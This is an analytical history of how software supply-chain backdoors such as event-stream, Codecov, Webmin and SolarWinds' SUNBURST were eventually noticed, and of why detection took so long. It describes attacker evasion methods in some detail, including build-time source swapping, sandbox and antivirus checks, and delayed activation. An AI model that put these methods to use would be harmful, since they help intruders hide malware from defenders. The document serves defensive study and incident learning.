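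By this calculation, Avast's first conclusion looks reasonable, because if a substantial number of machines had received a second stage, some should have been running Avast's software. But the 40 machines were not a random sample. They belonged to technology and telecommunications companies, which may have used other security products. The backdoor had also sent the attackers a list of the programs installed and running on each machine. Cisco Talos pointed out that the attackers could use this list to check in advance that the next stage would go undetected. In the formula, an attacker who avoids machines running a particular company's software reduces that company's *c* to zero, and exposing more machines no longer makes detection by that company more likely.

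Even a machine in the sample might have yielded little evidence. The second stage kept its malicious program in the Windows registry, the system's store of settings, and ran it from memory, so there was no ordinary program file to scan. It found the address of its next server through search pages on GitHub and WordPress, two sites that many companies' staff visit. Avast noticed that the two corporate networks with the most affected machines were missing from the attackers' final list of targets, which suggests that the attackers removed them after delivering the second stage. An investigator with only that list would have missed both networks.

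The first stage is harder to hide, because it has to reach everyone who installs the release. The NetSarang and CCleaner backdoors also had to contact a server from each machine to find out whether it was a target, and the financial firm noticed the lookups from NetSarang's. Attackers who already know their targets can put the list inside the program instead, as they did in the case that Kaspersky called ShadowHammer and made public in 2019. They had added a backdoor to signed copies of the tool that updates computers made by the Taiwanese company ASUS. The backdoor compared the machine's hardware address, which identifies its network card, with a built-in list. If the address was not on the list, the backdoor did not contact a server, so most owners had no odd traffic to notice. However, everyone who receives the program also receives the list, and analysts can try to recover it.

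Kaspersky found this backdoor with a new check for code hidden inside signed programs. The check works on any copy of the file, including one on a computer the attackers would have ignored, so Kaspersky did not need to see an attack on a chosen machine. Attackers cannot evade such a check by selecting only a few targets, though disguising the code better might work. The check can also be repeated, unlike the financial firm's attention to its DNS traffic.

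Some ASUS owners posted questions online about an ASUS update they couldn't explain while the malicious update was still going out, long before Kaspersky detected it. Their posts led to no investigation.

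## 2018 to 2021: users who noticed a warning or a wrong checksum

The ASUS owners' questions did not expose the compromise, but in two other cases a single user's question exposed one that no security company had reported. One of these users had seen a warning message, and the other had found a checksum that did not match. During the same period, Webmin, a tool for managing servers, contained a backdoor for more than a year, and its users had no warning or mismatched checksum to alert them.

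### event-stream and the outdated function

The npm package event-stream helps JavaScript programs process data piece by piece. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages and had not released a new version of event-stream for two years, although 3,931 other packages depended on it (Grander and Tal, 2018, *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*, written for the security company Snyk). A user called right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave them the right to publish the package. The maintainer of the xz compression tool later came to share control with a helpful newcomer in a similar way.

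The new maintainer, right9ctrl, began with harmless changes. On 9 September right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which added a small, still harmless package called flatmap-stream that someone had published a month earlier under another name. A week later right9ctrl removed it and released version 4.0.0, so the latest source code looked clean, but programs set to use a version in the 3 series still received 3.3.6. The attack came on 5 October in a new version of flatmap-stream, which npm then delivered with each fresh installation of event-stream 3.3.6. The malicious code was only in the package's minified file, a compressed copy that computers run and people rarely read.

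The attacker encrypted most of the code and decrypted it with createDecipher, a function built into Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The function turns a password into a key by a weak method, so the Node.js developers were retiring it in stages. According to Node.js' *Deprecated APIs*, version 10 deprecated the function only in the documentation, and version 11 printed a warning when a program used it. Node Weekly (2018), a newsletter, announced version 11 on 25 October. Four days later Jayden Seric, a developer, complained that nodemon, a popular programming tool that relied on event-stream, had started to print "crypto.createDecipher is deprecated".

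The attacker targeted a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. Every JavaScript project can have a short description, which npm passes to the programs that run in it, and the malicious code tried this description as the password to decrypt the next part of the attack. Only Copay's description, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", worked. The second part acted only when Copay's developers ran the commands that build the phone and desktop apps, and it then hid a third part in another component of the wallet. On users' devices, the third part looked for accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to the attacker's server. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that Copay at first believed it had released no affected version, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

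Unlike the NetSarang backdoor, this one did not need to contact a server to find out whether it had reached its target, so monitoring network traffic would have revealed nothing in projects other than Copay. But the code could test a password only by trying to decrypt with it, so it also called createDecipher in projects unrelated to Bitcoin, and under version 11 each call produced the warning. The password was also easy to guess because package descriptions are public. A user called maths22 tried the descriptions of many npm packages until one worked.

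### Why the warning took three weeks to follow up

Seric opened a GitHub discussion, *Deprecation warning at start*, in which he attributed the warning to a fault in nodemon, saying it shouldn't have been using an outdated function. Several people replied that they had the same problem. One of them posted a stack trace, a list of the files and lines that were running when the warning appeared, with flatmap-stream's minified file at the top.

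On 20 November a user called FallingSnow recognised the code as an attack. When another participant asked how, FallingSnow explained that following the trace had led to "some very strange code that looked like an obfuscated payload". This took no special tools or access, but most people had no reason to open the file, because deprecation warnings are common and nearly always mean that a programmer has not updated something. Grander and Tal's timeline also lists reports that another user, NewEraCracker, filed with both event-stream and nodemon the day before, so FallingSnow may not have been the only person looking.

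The recognition gap was 22 days, and the exposure time was 46 days from the first malicious version of flatmap-stream. npm removed the package on 26 November, six days after someone publicly identified the attack, and new installations continued until then. Tarr couldn't withdraw it because he had given away his right to publish. npm says its security team was first notified that morning, when the story also began to spread on social media. Seric objected that he had reported the package to npm several days earlier.

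One participant in the discussion remarked that two letters had made the difference, because the recommended replacement for createDecipher is createDecipheriv. The newer function also needs a properly derived key, but someone who had written three layers of hidden code could easily have made the change. The documentation for version 10 had already marked the old function as deprecated. Grander and Tal thought that without the warning the attack would probably have stayed hidden for a long time, which is a plausible guess. A user who lost 100 bitcoin would certainly have investigated, but would have had to trace the loss through the wallet to a component of one of its components.

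The discovery depended on someone reading the file, but also on two things the defenders did not control, a mistake by the attacker and a Node.js release that happened to come less than three weeks after the malicious code.

### Codecov and the published checksum

Codecov measures how much of a program its automated tests exercise. Customers ran a script called the Bash Uploader on their build and test servers to send in the results. An attacker found a key to Codecov's online storage inside a software image the company offered for public download, and used the key to change the script. Codecov dates the first change to 31 January 2021 in its *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021).

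The attacker added one line that sent an outside machine the address of the customer's source code repository and all the server's environment variables. These variables often include passwords and access keys. The command timed out after half a second and ignored any error, so the script still did its normal job even if the attacker's machine was down. Customers would have seen no change in their test results.

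On the morning of 1 April a customer reported that the script's checksum was wrong. The check works like this:

1. The supplier computes the finished file's digest with a function such as SHA-256, which gives a string of 64 characters.
2. The supplier publishes the string somewhere other than the server that holds the file. Codecov published it on GitHub.
3. The customer downloads the file and saves it without running it.
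4. The customer runs the saved copy through the same function.
5. The customer compares the two strings and runs the file only if they match.

The tampering was detectable because Codecov kept the checksum on GitHub, and the attacker's stolen key opened Codecov's storage but not its GitHub account. If Codecov had kept the checksum beside the script, the attacker could have replaced both.

The exposure time was 60 days. The recognition gap was a few hours at most, if no other customer had seen a mismatch earlier, because a wrong checksum directly identifies the supplier's file as the problem. Codecov repaired the script the same day but waited until 15 April to tell customers, saying it needed time to investigate. During those two weeks, customers didn't know they should replace the stolen passwords and keys. CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021) later urged them to do so immediately.

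### Why so few customers compared the checksums

Codecov admits in its *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) that it had not properly explained how to use the checksums it had always offered. Programmers commonly install such scripts with a single command that downloads the file and immediately runs it, which skips steps 3 to 5. Codecov published clearer instructions only after the attack. *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) gives commands that save the script, find its version number and check the script against the checksums published for that version.

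Other customers never handled the script themselves, because ready-made connections between Codecov and services such as GitHub and CircleCI fetched it for them. Codecov later made these connections check the script too, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stinner (2021), in *Code coverage on the CI*, pointed out on 29 April, two weeks after the public warning, that even the Python programming language's own test systems were still running the script without validating it.

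The attacker also made the check less reliable by having the malicious line present only during 108 separate periods. A customer who compared checksums outside those periods would have found nothing wrong, and one who got a mismatch and tried again later might have dismissed it as a faulty download. Codecov has not published the total length of these periods. If they covered a tenth of the two months, a customer who checked at ten random moments would have had a 65% chance of seeing a mismatch, and at least one of ten such customers would almost certainly have seen one. Two months without a report therefore suggests that very few customers were checking, or that some saw a mismatch and did not report it.

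Codecov could have made the same comparison itself by regularly downloading its script as a customer would, but it had no such check and added an automatic alert for changes to the script only afterwards. Nobody has said whether the customer who reported the mismatch checked routinely or happened to check that day. Either way, the comparison depends less on luck than the event-stream discovery did, because it doesn't require a mistake by the attacker and any customer can do it at every download.

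### Webmin, where no user recognised the backdoor

Webmin lets administrators manage Unix servers through a web page. In April 2018 an attacker broke into the machine its developers used to build releases and altered the script that changes passwords. The attacker set back the file's timestamp, so the change didn't appear when the developers compared their files with the recorded source code. Version 1.890 was released with a backdoor that let anyone who knew about it run commands with full control of the server.

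Webmin's author, Jamie Cameron, explained the compromise in Duo (2019), a security company's news site. Somebody replaced the altered file with the clean version from GitHub, but in July 2018 the attacker changed it again. This time the backdoor worked only if the administrator had enabled an option for users with expired passwords. In September the developers moved to a new build machine, but they copied the build directory, including the altered file, from a backup. Because they had retired the old machine, they could no longer find out how the attacker had got in.

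Unlike the NetSarang backdoor, which contacted its operators every eight hours, the Webmin backdoor did nothing until someone sent it a specially written password request. Administrators therefore had no regular traffic or on-screen warning to notice. Only servers that someone attacked would have traces of such a request in their logs. Comparing checksums wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, because the attacker altered the file before the developers packaged it.

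On 10 August 2019 a Turkish researcher, Özkan Mustafa Akkuş, presented the flaw as an ordinary vulnerability at the DEF CON security conference and released a working exploit without telling the developers. The developers heard about it on 17 August, found that none of them had written the code, and released a clean version the same day. Joe Cooper, a developer, wrote in *Webmin 1.930 and Usermin 1.780 released* (2019) that the code had never been in the project's GitHub repositories. He suspected Akkuş had found the flaw with automated testing or read about it on a hackers' site without fully understanding it. Cooper was guessing, and was annoyed at the lack of notice, so how Akkuş found the flaw remains unclear.

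The Hacker News (2019) reports that an administrator flagged the odd code in late 2018, but that the developers took it for their own mistake. If so, the recognition gap was more than seven months. The replacement of the altered file in 2018 may have been another missed chance, though Cameron's account doesn't explain why the file was replaced.

Public disclosure alerted other attackers to the backdoor. A search at the time found more than 13,000 servers on the internet running version 1.890, in which the backdoor was open by default. Users of Webmin's forum later found log entries from 14 August, three days before the developers released the fix, that recorded failed attempts to use the backdoor.

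### Comparing the delivered copy with the source

| | event-stream | Codecov | Webmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First malicious release | 5 October 2018 | 31 January 2021 | By 16 July 2018 |
| First recorded alarm | 29 October 2018 | 1 April 2021 | Late 2018, if The Hacker News is right |
| Recognition | 20 November 2018 | 1 April 2021 | 17 August 2019 |
| Exposure time | 46 days | 60 days | At least 397 days |
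| What the discovery required | A visible warning, and a user who opened the file behind it | A published checksum, and a customer who compared it | A researcher's public exploit, and developers who checked whether the code was theirs |

In all three cases the attacker changed the copy that users received but left the public source code clean, so anyone who compared the two could have found the difference without waiting for a warning. Webmin consists largely of readable Perl scripts, so a program could have compared each release with GitHub line by line. For flatmap-stream, someone would have had to generate a new minified file from the source and check it against the published one. Compiled programs are harder to check because two legitimate builds of the same source often differ. Customers of a company that keeps its source code private can't make the comparison at all.

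## 2019 to 2020: SolarWinds and the alerts before FireEye's

Customers could not compare Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program, with its source code, which the company kept private. SolarWinds could not have found the tampering by reading the source either, because the attackers changed the code only while a build server was turning it into a program. The backdoor, SUNBURST, reached customers in the spring of 2020. The security company FireEye exposed it that December, after finding the attackers in its own network. By then at least three other organisations had noticed trouble on an Orion server, and two of them had told SolarWinds.

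Krebs on Security (2020), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that about 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers used Orion, including many federal agencies and large companies. SolarWinds itself estimated that at most 18,000 customers received the compromised update. In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* lists the many names that security companies had given the group before then.

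### From the break-in to the disclosure

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, gave the company's first timeline. It starts in September 2019 with the earliest suspicious activity that investigators had found by then, which Krebs on Security (2021) dates to 4 September. In October SolarWinds shipped an Orion update with changes that seem to have been a test of whether the attackers could get their own code into a release. The update did not yet contain the backdoor. The tests continued through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*.

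The attackers also prepared for the victims they expected by acquiring internet domains. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that they had acquired one by August 2019 and most of the others between December and March.

On 20 February 2020 the attackers began using an improved tool to put SUNBURST into Orion. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which made the attack public, found several malicious updates that SolarWinds had signed between March and May. On 24 March SolarWinds signed the update that FireEye later analysed. Customers saw a routine release offering "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. FireEye told SolarWinds about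 the backdoor on 12 December, and both companies announced it the next day.

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. The SEC alleged that the attackers had entered in January 2019, earlier than previously reported, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). It said they had logged in to SolarWinds' VPN using stolen passwords and a device the company did not manage, then read several million staff emails.

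The table counts each measure to 12 December 2020. Where only the month of the starting event is public, it gives a range.

| Measure | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | January 2019, the SEC's date for the first login | 681 to 711 |
| Dwell time | 4 September 2019, SolarWinds' first published date | 465 |
| Exposure time | October 2019, the trial release | 408 to 438 |
| Exposure time | 24 March 2020, when SolarWinds signed the update that FireEye analysed | 263 |
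| Recognition gap | May 2020, when a government agency warned SolarWinds | 195 to 225 |

The 263-day figure is the most useful for comparing SolarWinds with the hijacked updates of 2017, because it leaves out the trial release, which couldn't harm anyone. It is more than three times the 74 days for M.E.Doc, the longest of those three cases. Customers could install the backdoor for even longer. A security researcher told Krebs that the malicious updates were still on SolarWinds' download server on the evening of 15 December, two days after the announcement.

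The recognition gap could also be longer. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds learned in early 2020 of attacks on some smaller customers that could be traced to a break-in at SolarWinds, according to ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians*. In its January 2021 account, SolarWinds connected only two earlier customer incidents with SUNBURST. It is unclear whether the people behind SUNBURST also attacked the smaller customers.

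### How SUNSPOT changed the code during the build

The tool that inserted the backdoor was a separate program on SolarWinds' build server. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, named it SUNSPOT and analysed it in CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*. It worked as follows:

1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server started, under a file name that resembled a normal part of Windows.
2. Once a second, it looked for MsBuild, the Microsoft program that turns source code into finished software.
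3. When MsBuild was running, SUNSPOT read the program's instructions from memory to find out whether it was building Orion.
4. If so, SUNSPOT computed the digest of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and continued only if the file was exactly the version the attackers expected.
5. It made a backup of the file and put a version containing SUNBURST in its place before MsBuild read it.
6. When the build had finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

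SolarWinds then signed and published the result as usual. A developer who opened InventoryManager.cs before or after the build would have seen the genuine code. The swap took place in the build server's working copy, so the repository's history would have contained nothing unusual either.

In December 2020 the security company ReversingLabs concluded that the attackers had modified the library's source code directly, as The Hacker News (2020) reported. That was true of the code that the build server compiled, but the modification lasted only as long as each build, as became clear when SUNSPOT was made public in January 2021. SolarWinds' developers would have had months to find a permanent change.

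The attackers seem to have worried most about a failed build, because a developer would have investigated it. The digest check in step 4 prevented one common cause of failure, a backdoored file that no longer fitted the rest of the program. The attackers could also signal SUNSPOT to finish its current work and stop, so they didn't have to kill it halfway through a swap. They surrounded their code with instructions that switched off compiler warnings, which would otherwise have appeared in the build logs. A similar warning had exposed the event-stream attack less than two years earlier.

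SUNSPOT's encryption key also appears in several popular video games. CrowdStrike thought the attackers might have chosen it because a scanner looking for it would also flag the games.

SolarWinds could have caught the swap by building the same source on a second server that the attackers didn't control and comparing the two programs, allowing for the usual differences between builds. It could also have watched for source files that changed during a build. The company said its build process was common throughout the industry. This claim helped its defence, but it was probably true, in which case other suppliers would have missed SUNSPOT too.

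Security software on the build server might have caught the attackers. CrowdStrike later reported that it had run the SUNSPOT file through a machine-learning detector released in September 2019, about five months before the attackers built the file. The detector flagged it with high confidence. However, CrowdStrike sells the detector and ran the test already knowing the file was malicious. A fair test would also count the harmless programs the detector flags, because whoever reviews the alerts has to sort through those too. Still, the result suggests that the attackers were easiest to find on the build server during the months when only SolarWinds could have found them.

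Vinoth Kumar, a security researcher, said he warned SolarWinds in November 2019 that a simple password for its download site was publicly visible in its GitHub repository. The SUNSPOT attackers didn't need that password, which alone would have let an attacker replace finished files, as happened at Codecov, but not sign them.

### Why SUNBURST drew so little notice

Most customers who installed SUNBURST could see almost no sign of it. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the checks the malware made before any outside contact.

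The backdoor first waited until its file had been on the machine for 12 to 14 days, with the exact delay chosen at random. An administrator who tested the update for a week before installing it everywhere would have found nothing, and by the time the backdoor started, the update was no longer an obvious explanation for anything odd.

SUNBURST then checked the machine's Windows domain (an organisation's centrally managed group of computers). It stopped if the machine did not belong to one, or if the domain's name contained a listed term such as "test" or "solarwinds". Analysts who ran the file on an isolated machine, and SolarWinds' own testers, would therefore have seen ordinary behaviour.

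In its third check, SUNBURST compared the programs, drivers and services on the machine with a list of antivirus and analysis tools. If it found certain programs or drivers, it waited and tried again later. It changed the settings of listed services so that they would not start after the next reboot. The attackers stored the list as hashes instead of names, so researchers had to guess names and hash them to learn which tools were on it.

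After passing these checks, SUNBURST made a DNS lookup for an address under the domain avsvmcloud.com. The address resembled those of Amazon's cloud services and contained the victim's network name in encoded form. Lookups were sometimes hours apart. The reply from the attackers' server could make the backdoor keep waiting, shut down permanently, or contact another server for commands.

Lookups like these had given away the NetSarang backdoor, but an Orion server communicates with much of the network by design, so an extra lookup was probably harder to spot there than on a payment system. When SUNBURST began communicating more fully, it disguised its messages as those of the Orion Improvement Program, through which Orion normally sends usage data to SolarWinds. It stored the information it collected in Orion's settings files.

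The attackers followed up at very few of the organisations they had reached. SecurityWeek reported that only a few hundred received further malware, while Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* put the number at dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies. Even 100 victims out of 18,000 would be one in 180, a far larger share than the one in 57,000 whom the CCleaner attackers chose. Yet customers were exposed to SUNBURST more than nine times as long, so choosing few targets cannot fully explain how long it stayed hidden.

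The attackers' behavior inside the networks they chose also helped them stay hidden. FireEye called their operational security some of the best it had seen. They often used separate servers for each victim, gave those servers the names of real machines in the victim's network, and logged in from internet addresses in the victim's country. To run a tool, they would replace a legitimate program with their own, run it, and put the original back. Once they could log in with genuine passwords, they removed the backdoor. An investigator who noticed them at that stage would have found a misused employee account and little evidence connecting it to Orion.

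### The second phone at FireEye

That was how FireEye's investigation began. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, required its staff to confirm their logins to the company's VPN with a registered device as well as a password. The sequence of events is public mainly because Kevin Mandia, the company's chief executive, and other staff described it to journalists, whose accounts r-dube, in *FireEye Breach Discovery*, compiled:

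1. The attackers already had an employee's user name and password, and registered a new phone under that employee's name.
2. The registration triggered an automatic alert to both the employee and the security team.
3. The employee told the security team that the phone belonged to someone else.
4. The security team investigated and concluded that somebody had broken into the company's network. They did not yet know that Orion was involved.

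On 8 December, while its investigators were still looking for how the intruders had got in, FireEye announced that they had stolen about 300 of the tools it uses to test its clients' defences. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technical officer, said the investigators "looked through 50,000 lines of source code" and found the backdoor in SolarWinds' software, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). FireEye contacted SolarWinds and law enforcement only after that. It declined to tell Krebs exactly when it had learned of the intrusion, so the time between the phone alert and the discovery of the backdoor is uncertain.

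FireEye could read the code without SolarWinds' private source because Orion uses Microsoft's .NET system, and analysts can convert a finished .NET program back into something close to its source. SUNSPOT's file swapping could not mislead them because they were reading the code customers had received. SUNBURST was still hard to recognise because the attackers had written it in the style of the surrounding code, with plausible names, and placed it in a component that contained a great deal of genuine Orion code.

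Three things helped FireEye. First, the alert was about a phone, and the employee could say for certain whether it was theirs, while hardly anyone in an office knows whether a server should be looking up a particular address. Second, the security team kept investigating after it had confirmed the break-in. Third, FireEye's business is investigating break-ins, so unlike most of the 18,000 recipients, it had people who could read tens of thousands of lines of another company's code.

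Other victims' security teams had no reason to expect a clue like the phone. At an American think tank, the same attackers got past the second login check by stealing the secret key that linked its mail server to the login service Duo, which let them calculate valid codes themselves, according to Unit 42. If they had done something similar at FireEye, there would have been no new phone and no alert. This method requires control of a server that holds such a key, and it is not known whether the attackers had that at FireEye or why they chose to register a phone.

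Alan Paller, director of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, thought the attackers had probably ranked targets by their value and by the skill of the people hunting for malware there. His guess fits their behaviour, and if he was right, FireEye was among the riskiest targets. The attackers got FireEye's tools, but breaching the company exposed their whole operation. Within two days of the announcement, Microsoft and its partners had taken control of avsvmcloud.com and were using the backdoor's shutdown command to disable it on customers' machines.

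### The Justice Department, May 2020

The first organisation known to have warned SolarWinds was part of the US Justice Department. Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) identifies it as the US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases. The program reported suspicious activity associated with Orion, and was almost certainly the agency that the SEC says told SolarWinds in May 2020 that its software might be compromised.

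SolarWinds investigated with the customer and two outside security companies, which it did not name. They found neither the cause nor the malicious code. In June, Brown wrote that it was "very concerning" that the attacker might have been looking to use Orion, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*. The alert passed the first three steps to discovery, and four organisations pursued it as far as Orion. It failed at the fourth because nobody connected the activity with code that SolarWinds had shipped.

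The investigators may have missed SUNBURST because they were looking for a vulnerability, a programming mistake that an attacker could exploit from outside. SolarWinds later said it had investigated various vulnerabilities in Orion during this period and fixed them as usual. An engineer looking for a mistake would naturally read the stored source code, where SUNBURST never appeared. To find it, someone had to suspect that the released program differed from its source.

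The attackers left the build system in June, while the investigation was under way. If the SEC's account is right, they had been able to read SolarWinds' email throughout, so they might have known about the investigation, but nobody has shown that it made them leave. By June they already had backdoors in thousands of networks, and continuing to add the code to every build would have brought more risk than benefit. Anyone who tested a version of Orion built after that would have found it clean.

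### Volexity at the think tank, summer 2020

Volexity, a company that investigates break-ins, came to suspect Orion independently. It dealt with three intrusions by the same group at the think tank in late 2019 and 2020. In the first, the attackers had gone undetected for several years. After Volexity removed them, they returned through a flaw in Microsoft's mail server software and calculated the Duo codes during this second intrusion. In June and July 2020 they returned again, through Orion (SecurityWeek and Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* both summarise Volexity's account). Each time they wanted particular people's emails.

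Volexity concluded at the time that the infection had probably come from the think tank's SolarWinds server, but it could not work out how. An unknown flaw in Orion seemed as possible as any other explanation. Volexity therefore felt it was "not in a position to report the circumstances surrounding the breach to SolarWinds" (quoted in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails at US Think Tank*, 2020).

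This alert also stopped at the fourth step. Volexity had identified the right server and was missing only the mechanism. Its caution was reasonable, since many reports to suppliers turn out to be a customer's own misconfiguration, and an investigator's duties to a client can limit what it shares. But SolarWinds was already trying to explain a similar problem at another customer. If Volexity had reported only that it thought the attackers came in through the SolarWinds server, and that it didn't know how, SolarWinds would have had a second, independent case by July.

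### Palo Alto Networks, autumn 2020

The third alert came at Palo Alto Networks, which had more security staff than almost any other Orion customer. On 29 September one of its Orion servers looked up an address under avsvmcloud.com. On 5 October the server downloaded Cobalt Strike Beacon, a program made for testing defences that attackers often use to control machines. Palo Alto's own endpoint detection blocked the program as it tried to run. Staff isolated the server, checked that the rest of the network was secure and notified SolarWinds.

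They concluded the attack had failed and nothing had been stolen. Unit 42 later wrote that the company had thought it was "an isolated incident" until SolarWinds' December announcement. Unlike the two earlier alerts, this one stopped largely at the third step. The staff pursued it until they knew their own network was safe, and Unit 42 describes no further attempt to find out how the malicious program had reached the server. Morphisec's customers had reacted in much the same way in 2017, when its software blocked CCleaner.

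Palo Alto also had data that could have connected its server with other victims. It runs a DNS service for customers, and after the announcement Unit 42 searched that service's records for avsvmcloud.com and found requests in every month from April to November, with a peak in July. The same search in October would have found this obscure domain in other organisations' records, and asking them which machines had made the requests would have led to their Orion servers. But the staff would first have had to link the lookup of 29 September to the program they blocked six days later, and it isn't clear when they did. The company's own security staff would also have had to search customer data, which they had no reason to do after an attack that had apparently failed.

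SolarWinds was the only organisation that had received both the government's report and Palo Alto's. According to the SEC's complaint, Brown and his colleagues recognised that the two attacks were similar. But when a security company, almost certainly Palo Alto, asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything similar before, an employee said no and then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied" (Insurance Journal, 2023). The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) dates the message to October 2020.

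These are the SEC's allegations. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of its case, but such a ruling doesn't decide whether the alleged events took place. SolarWinds says the second incident was in November, which is hard to reconcile with Palo Alto's dates, but the company agrees that it knew of two incidents and didn't find the malicious code in either.

If the employee had said yes, Palo Alto's investigators would have learned that an unrelated organisation running Orion had had the same problem, and they could have compared what they knew with that customer's findings. Someone would still have had to read Orion's code, but Palo Alto had people who could do that, and it had a copy of the malicious file on the server it had just isolated. The blocked attack took place 68 days before FireEye told SolarWinds about the malicious code in its software.

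## After SolarWinds: what searches of old records turned up

FireEye's announcement on 13 December 2020 allowed SolarWinds customers that had noticed nothing all year to search their old records for the attackers' traces. Palo Alto Networks began offering companies a quick assessment on 18 December, and more than 600 asked for one within four days, according to Unit 42. Over the following year or so, investigators found more malware by the same group, victims who had never used Orion, and a different group's backdoor on Orion servers.

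### How a look-back search works

Investigators who take an attack apart usually publish its indicators, traces that other people can search for. There are three main kinds.

| Indicator | Where a defender looks | How an attacker avoids a match |
|---|---|---|
| The digest of a malicious file | Disks, backups, and endpoint detection's records of programs that ran | Change any part of the file |
| The domain or address of the attacker's server | DNS and firewall logs | Use a different server for each victim |
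| A behaviour | Endpoint detection and login records | Behave like the victim's own administrators |

Searching for a file's digest almost never flags a harmless file by accident, but it finds only exact copies. Behaviour is harder for an attacker to change, though searching for it produces more false alarms. CISA recommends one fairly precise behavioural check, which looks for files that have a common program's name but a different program's digest. In a case it investigated, an intruder had renamed a tool that can copy passwords out of memory to look like the victim's logging software.

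Searching old records for file hashes and domains worked well for SUNBURST because a supply-chain attacker has to reuse the first stage. Thousands of customers had received the same few files, and their servers had looked up addresses under the same domain. But the attackers could make everything they installed later different for each victim.

Searches also depend on how long an organisation keeps its logs. If a customer kept DNS records for 90 days, its records went back only to 14 September on the day of FireEye's announcement. The requests in Unit 42's records had peaked in July, so a customer whose server made its last request that month would have found nothing in its logs. It could still have found the malicious Orion file if nobody had replaced it. Microsoft had seen the attackers using GoldMax, a backdoor that the same group installed later, in August and September 2020. It described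 the backdoor on 4 March 2021, when 90 days of logs went back only to 4 December.

Complete logs don't help much if the attackers use new domains and malware for each victim. In *Another BRICKSTORM* (2025), Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues found no domain or malware sample that the BRICKSTORM attackers had used at more than one victim. They recommend searching for the attackers' methods instead. For example, a firewall's management address normally contacts only the manufacturer, so a connection from it to anywhere else is worth investigating. They also recommend scanning backups, because in several cases the attackers had deleted the backdoor and investigators found it only in old backup images.

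### SUPERNOVA, another group's backdoor

The indicators FireEye published with its announcement included a file that turned out to come from a different attacker, as r-dube's chronology shows. The file, now called SUPERNOVA, imitated a genuine Orion component and let an attacker send code to the server, which ran it in memory.

Five days later Microsoft concluded that a different attacker was probably responsible for SUPERNOVA, The Hacker News (2020) reported. SUPERNOVA lacked the valid SolarWinds signature that SUNBURST had, so somebody had probably placed it on each server separately. FireEye later withdrew SUPERNOVA from the list.

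The security company Secureworks had already seen SUPERNOVA without knowing its significance. In November 2020 its staff were responding to a break-in at a client, where an intruder had used a flaw in Orion to get past the login and install a file. Mike McLellan, a director at the company, told The CyberWire that it later became clear the file was SUPERNOVA.

The November intruder went straight to two particular servers, as if already familiar with the network. Secureworks compared the case with an August break-in at the same client that it had been unable to attribute. Both times the intruder used an identical command to steal passwords, saved the result in the same place, and used the same three administrator accounts. The August intruder had probably first got in as early as 2018, through a different program, so the same intruder may have been in the client's network for about two years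 (Secureworks' *SUPERNOVA Web Shell Deployment Linked to SPIRAL Threat Group*). Secureworks suspects a Chinese group, partly because someone seems to have taken its monitoring software from the client's network and run it on the attackers' own computer, where the software reported in from a Chinese IP address.

CISA found SUPERNOVA at an organisation where the intruder had been active from at least March 2020 to February 2021, about 11 months, the last two of them after FireEye had published the file's digest. The intruder logged in to the VPN through home internet connections in the United States, so the logins looked like those of staff working from home, and deleted the web server's logs for the day of the attack on Orion. CISA worked out the probable method of attack from the remaining evidence, including two requests in the next day's log. It did not name the group, but stolen passwords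 were put in a file called license.txt in Orion's web folder both there and at Secureworks' client, which suggests a connection.

Investigators found SUPERNOVA on only a few Orion servers. r-dube mentions a suggestion that its operators removed it from other servers between 8 December, when FireEye disclosed its own breach, and 13 December. This seems doubtful, because FireEye had not yet mentioned Orion and a separate group would have had no obvious reason to hurry.

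### GoldMax, uploaded 203 days before anyone explained it

On 13 August 2020 somebody uploaded a file called Lexicon.exe to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 60 security products and shares them with researchers. On 4 March 2021 Microsoft and FireEye identified it as a backdoor belonging to the SolarWinds attackers. Microsoft called it GoldMax and FireEye called it SUNSHUTTLE.

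The uploader apparently worked in the IT department of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Krebs on Security (2021) found that the same account had uploaded messages addressed to the department's staff over nearly two years. The attackers had reportedly been inside about three dozen NTIA email accounts, including those of senior leaders, since June. It is unclear what the staff did after the scan. A Commerce Department official later testified that the department was one of the first agencies to identify a possible systemic compromise. According to TechTarget, the official did not say when the NTIA first saw signs of one.

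Somebody found the abnormal file suspicious enough to upload it to VirusTotal four months before FireEye's announcement. The scan could not connect the file to Orion or to any other victim. The upload doesn't prove that the person recognised an attack, since people use VirusTotal to check many files that turn out to be harmless.

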